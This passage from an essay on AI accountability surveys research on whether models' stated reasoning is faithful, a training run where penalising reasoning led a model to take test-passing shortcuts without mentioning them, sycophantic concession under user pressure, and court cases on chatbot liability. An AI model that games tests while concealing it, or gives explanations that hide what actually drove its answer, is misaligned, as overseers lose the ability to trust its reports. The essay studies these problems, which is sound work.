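A reader who can check a proof doesn't need to know how its author found it. But when a reader can't check a model's medical recommendation, the explanation is useful mainly as evidence of how the model arrived at it. If the model based the recommendation on something else, the explanation is misleading even if every sentence in it is true.

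Researchers test whether a model's explanation reveals what influenced its answer by planting an influence and checking whether the model mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions for reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

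A model's reasoning can also be better than its answer. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes conversations in which a user objects for several turns. In the most common failure among models that were good at reasoning, the written reasoning stayed correct and reached the right option, but the model then gave the wrong one. A user who saw only the final answer would think the model had changed its mind, even though its written reasoning still supported the claim it had dropped.

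Training can widen the gap between what a model does and what it writes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut means earning the reward without properly doing the task, for example by writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't work. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model used 61% fewer words associated with shortcuts over the run, while features of its solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

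If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model went on mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so penalising the reasoning probably made the model mention them less. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the first run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

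The run was not part of any model that Google released, and one small run can't show how common the problem is. But it is a warning for anyone who hopes to train models to be accountable, because training a model to give acceptable reasons is easy to confuse with training it to give its real ones. Only the real reasons help a person decide whether to rely on the answer.

### Signalling doubt

A weather forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain on many days should see rain on about 70% of them. Researchers measure how far a model falls short of this by grouping its answers by confidence:

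calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose a model gives half its answers with 90% confidence and gets 80% of those right, and gives the other half with 60% confidence and gets 60% right. Its calibration error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

In 2023, OpenAI reported GPT-4's calibration error on multiple-choice questions, using the probability the model assigned to each option. The error was 0.007 after pretraining and 0.074 after the training that turned it into a chatbot. The pretrained model's probabilities were a good guide to when it was likely to be wrong, and the later training made them less reliable. GPT-4 is old, and developers have since made some models much more willing to decline a question, as the wide spread in hallucination rates indicates.

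A model also has to remain uncertain when a user presses it for a definite answer. The 8.0% in the table above is the share of conversations in which a model gave in to a user's repeated insistence and stated an exact figure that nobody could know.

### One conversation with Claude

Counting answers, as these experiments do, doesn't show what a partial withdrawal looks like. In November 2025, Muhammad asked Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. It answered that they can give lonely people "genuine comfort" and that a ban would be disproportionate. Muhammad then asked it to reconsider in harsher terms, such as "commodification of intimacy". It adopted the terms and called for stronger regulation, but still opposed a ban.

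Finally, Muhammad told Claude to suppose that long-term studies had found AI companions make people more withdrawn and worsen their mental health. Claude agreed that this would contradict the benefits it had claimed and said that prohibition would become "more defensible", but it never said that its earlier claim about comfort was false. Muhammad concludes that Claude described how a rational speaker would revise a position without quite revising its own.

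That verdict seems a little harsh, because the studies were hypothetical. If Ben had asked Ana to suppose that the barometer was rising, she could sensibly have said that she would withdraw her forecast in that case, while still standing by it. This is also only one conversation with one model, read by one person. Another run of the same prompts might have produced a plain retraction, and nobody tried the prompts on human volunteers for comparison. The case usefully illustrates what to look for, but it provides almost no evidence of how often models behave this way.

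Muhammad accepts that many people would have hedged in the same way, but replies that others can come back to a human speaker later, remind them of what they said, and hold them to the correction from then on. This is a good point, but it shifts the argument from the quality of Claude's answers to what happens after the conversation ends.

### Who pays for a chatbot's mistake

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for a flight. The chatbot said customers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days, but it linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought the ticket, applied, and didn't get the money.

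In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before British Columbia's small-claims tribunal that it was not liable for what its chatbot had said. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars. The tribunal's reasoning didn't depend on how the chatbot worked, about which the airline had given it no information.

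Later rulings have disagreed about how much care firms owe, though none has made a chatbot pay:

- In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a court in Georgia dismissed a radio host's defamation claim. ChatGPT had told a journalist that the host was accused of embezzling money. The court pointed to OpenAI's warnings about errors, and to the fact that the journalist hadn't believed the story.
- In September 2025, a court in Hamburg issued a preliminary injunction against xAI over a false statement by its chatbot Grok about the funding of Campact, a campaign group.
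- In a case reported in January 2026, a chatbot gave a user in China wrong information about a university and promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was mistaken. The user sued. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't make a binding promise, that its words did not bind the company either, and that the company had taken reasonable care.

The Hangzhou chatbot's output was a textbook example of a commitment, with a claim, a reaffirmation of that claim and a stated penalty, but the promise was worthless because nobody owed the money.

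Courts hold firms responsible for their chatbots for practical reasons. The firm chose to put the chatbot in front of customers, can correct or remove it, and has assets. Making the chatbot liable instead would have left Moffatt with a claim against something that owned nothing and given Air Canada less reason to fix the error.

People who use chatbots at work can be liable as well. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed court decisions invented by ChatGPT and then stood by them. Like Ben with the forecast, someone who repeats a chatbot's claim may be the one who has to defend it.

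### Identity, memory and sanctions

In a forum discussion titled *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?*, one participant argues that language models can't be responsible for anything, because they can't make amends or suffer penalties, and don't persist as one coherent thing. These are fair descriptions of most current chatbots. But the law can hold a company to its contracts, even though the company has no body and can't suffer, because it has a registered identity, keeps records and owns property that a court can take.

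A model would need an equivalent of each. Identity is difficult because thousands of copies may run at once and the developer may later replace the weights. Lawmakers could address this by defining a registered agent by its name and records, and by making its obligations survive a change of weights, as a company's debts survive a change of staff. Somebody would have to choose this way of counting agents, because no fact about neural networks makes it the correct one.

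Memory is more of an engineering problem. Suppose Air Canada's chatbot had kept a record of everyone it had told about the 90 days. When Moffatt complained, it could have corrected its answer, found the other customers and written to them. Withdrawing the claim in one conversation would then have withdrawn it in all of them. Marchal and colleagues expect future agents to remember events over long periods, perhaps years. But the airline could build such a record today without regarding the chatbot as responsible for anything.

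Sanctions are meant to change future conduct and to compensate the person who suffered the loss. Retraining a model can change its conduct, but it doesn't compensate anyone. A model could pay compensation only if it had money of its own, such as earnings, a deposit or an insurance policy. If the developer provided too small a deposit, the arrangement would mainly protect the developer, who could let one agent go bankrupt and register another.

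### Reliable conduct and granted status

Even among people, reliable conduct and legal status do not always go together. A fifteen-year-old who keeps every promise still cannot sign most of the binding contracts that a careless adult can.

Better training could produce most of this behavior. Targeted practice made models better at withdrawing claims, more reasoning stopped them from conceding on puzzles, and one instruction largely corrected the confusion about beliefs. Someone who thinks models merely imitate accountable speech should be less confident if a model withdrew a claim and, days later and without a reminder, no longer relied on it in other conversations, or if its stated reasons stayed accurate when researchers secretly changed what influenced its answer. Optimists should be less confident if these skills keep failing to transfer to new kinds of problem, or if models trained to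 sound accountable hide more, as happened in Google's run.

If the status of responsible speaker comes from a community, no experiment on a model could show that the model has it, and the relevant evidence would be about institutions. Suppose a country let people sue insured agents in their own right, and injured customers got their money as reliably as before while the agents made fewer mistakes. That would be a good argument for granting the status more widely. But if firms mostly used the law to avoid paying people like Moffatt, there would be a good argument for keeping responsibility with firms, however well the models behaved.

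Neither kind of result would persuade Floridi and colleagues, who hold that only a conscious being can have commitments. A company would fail that test too, unless its commitments belong to the people who run it. If they do, a chatbot's commitments could also belong to the people who run it, and what Air Canada's chatbot told customers would be Air Canada's own commitment.
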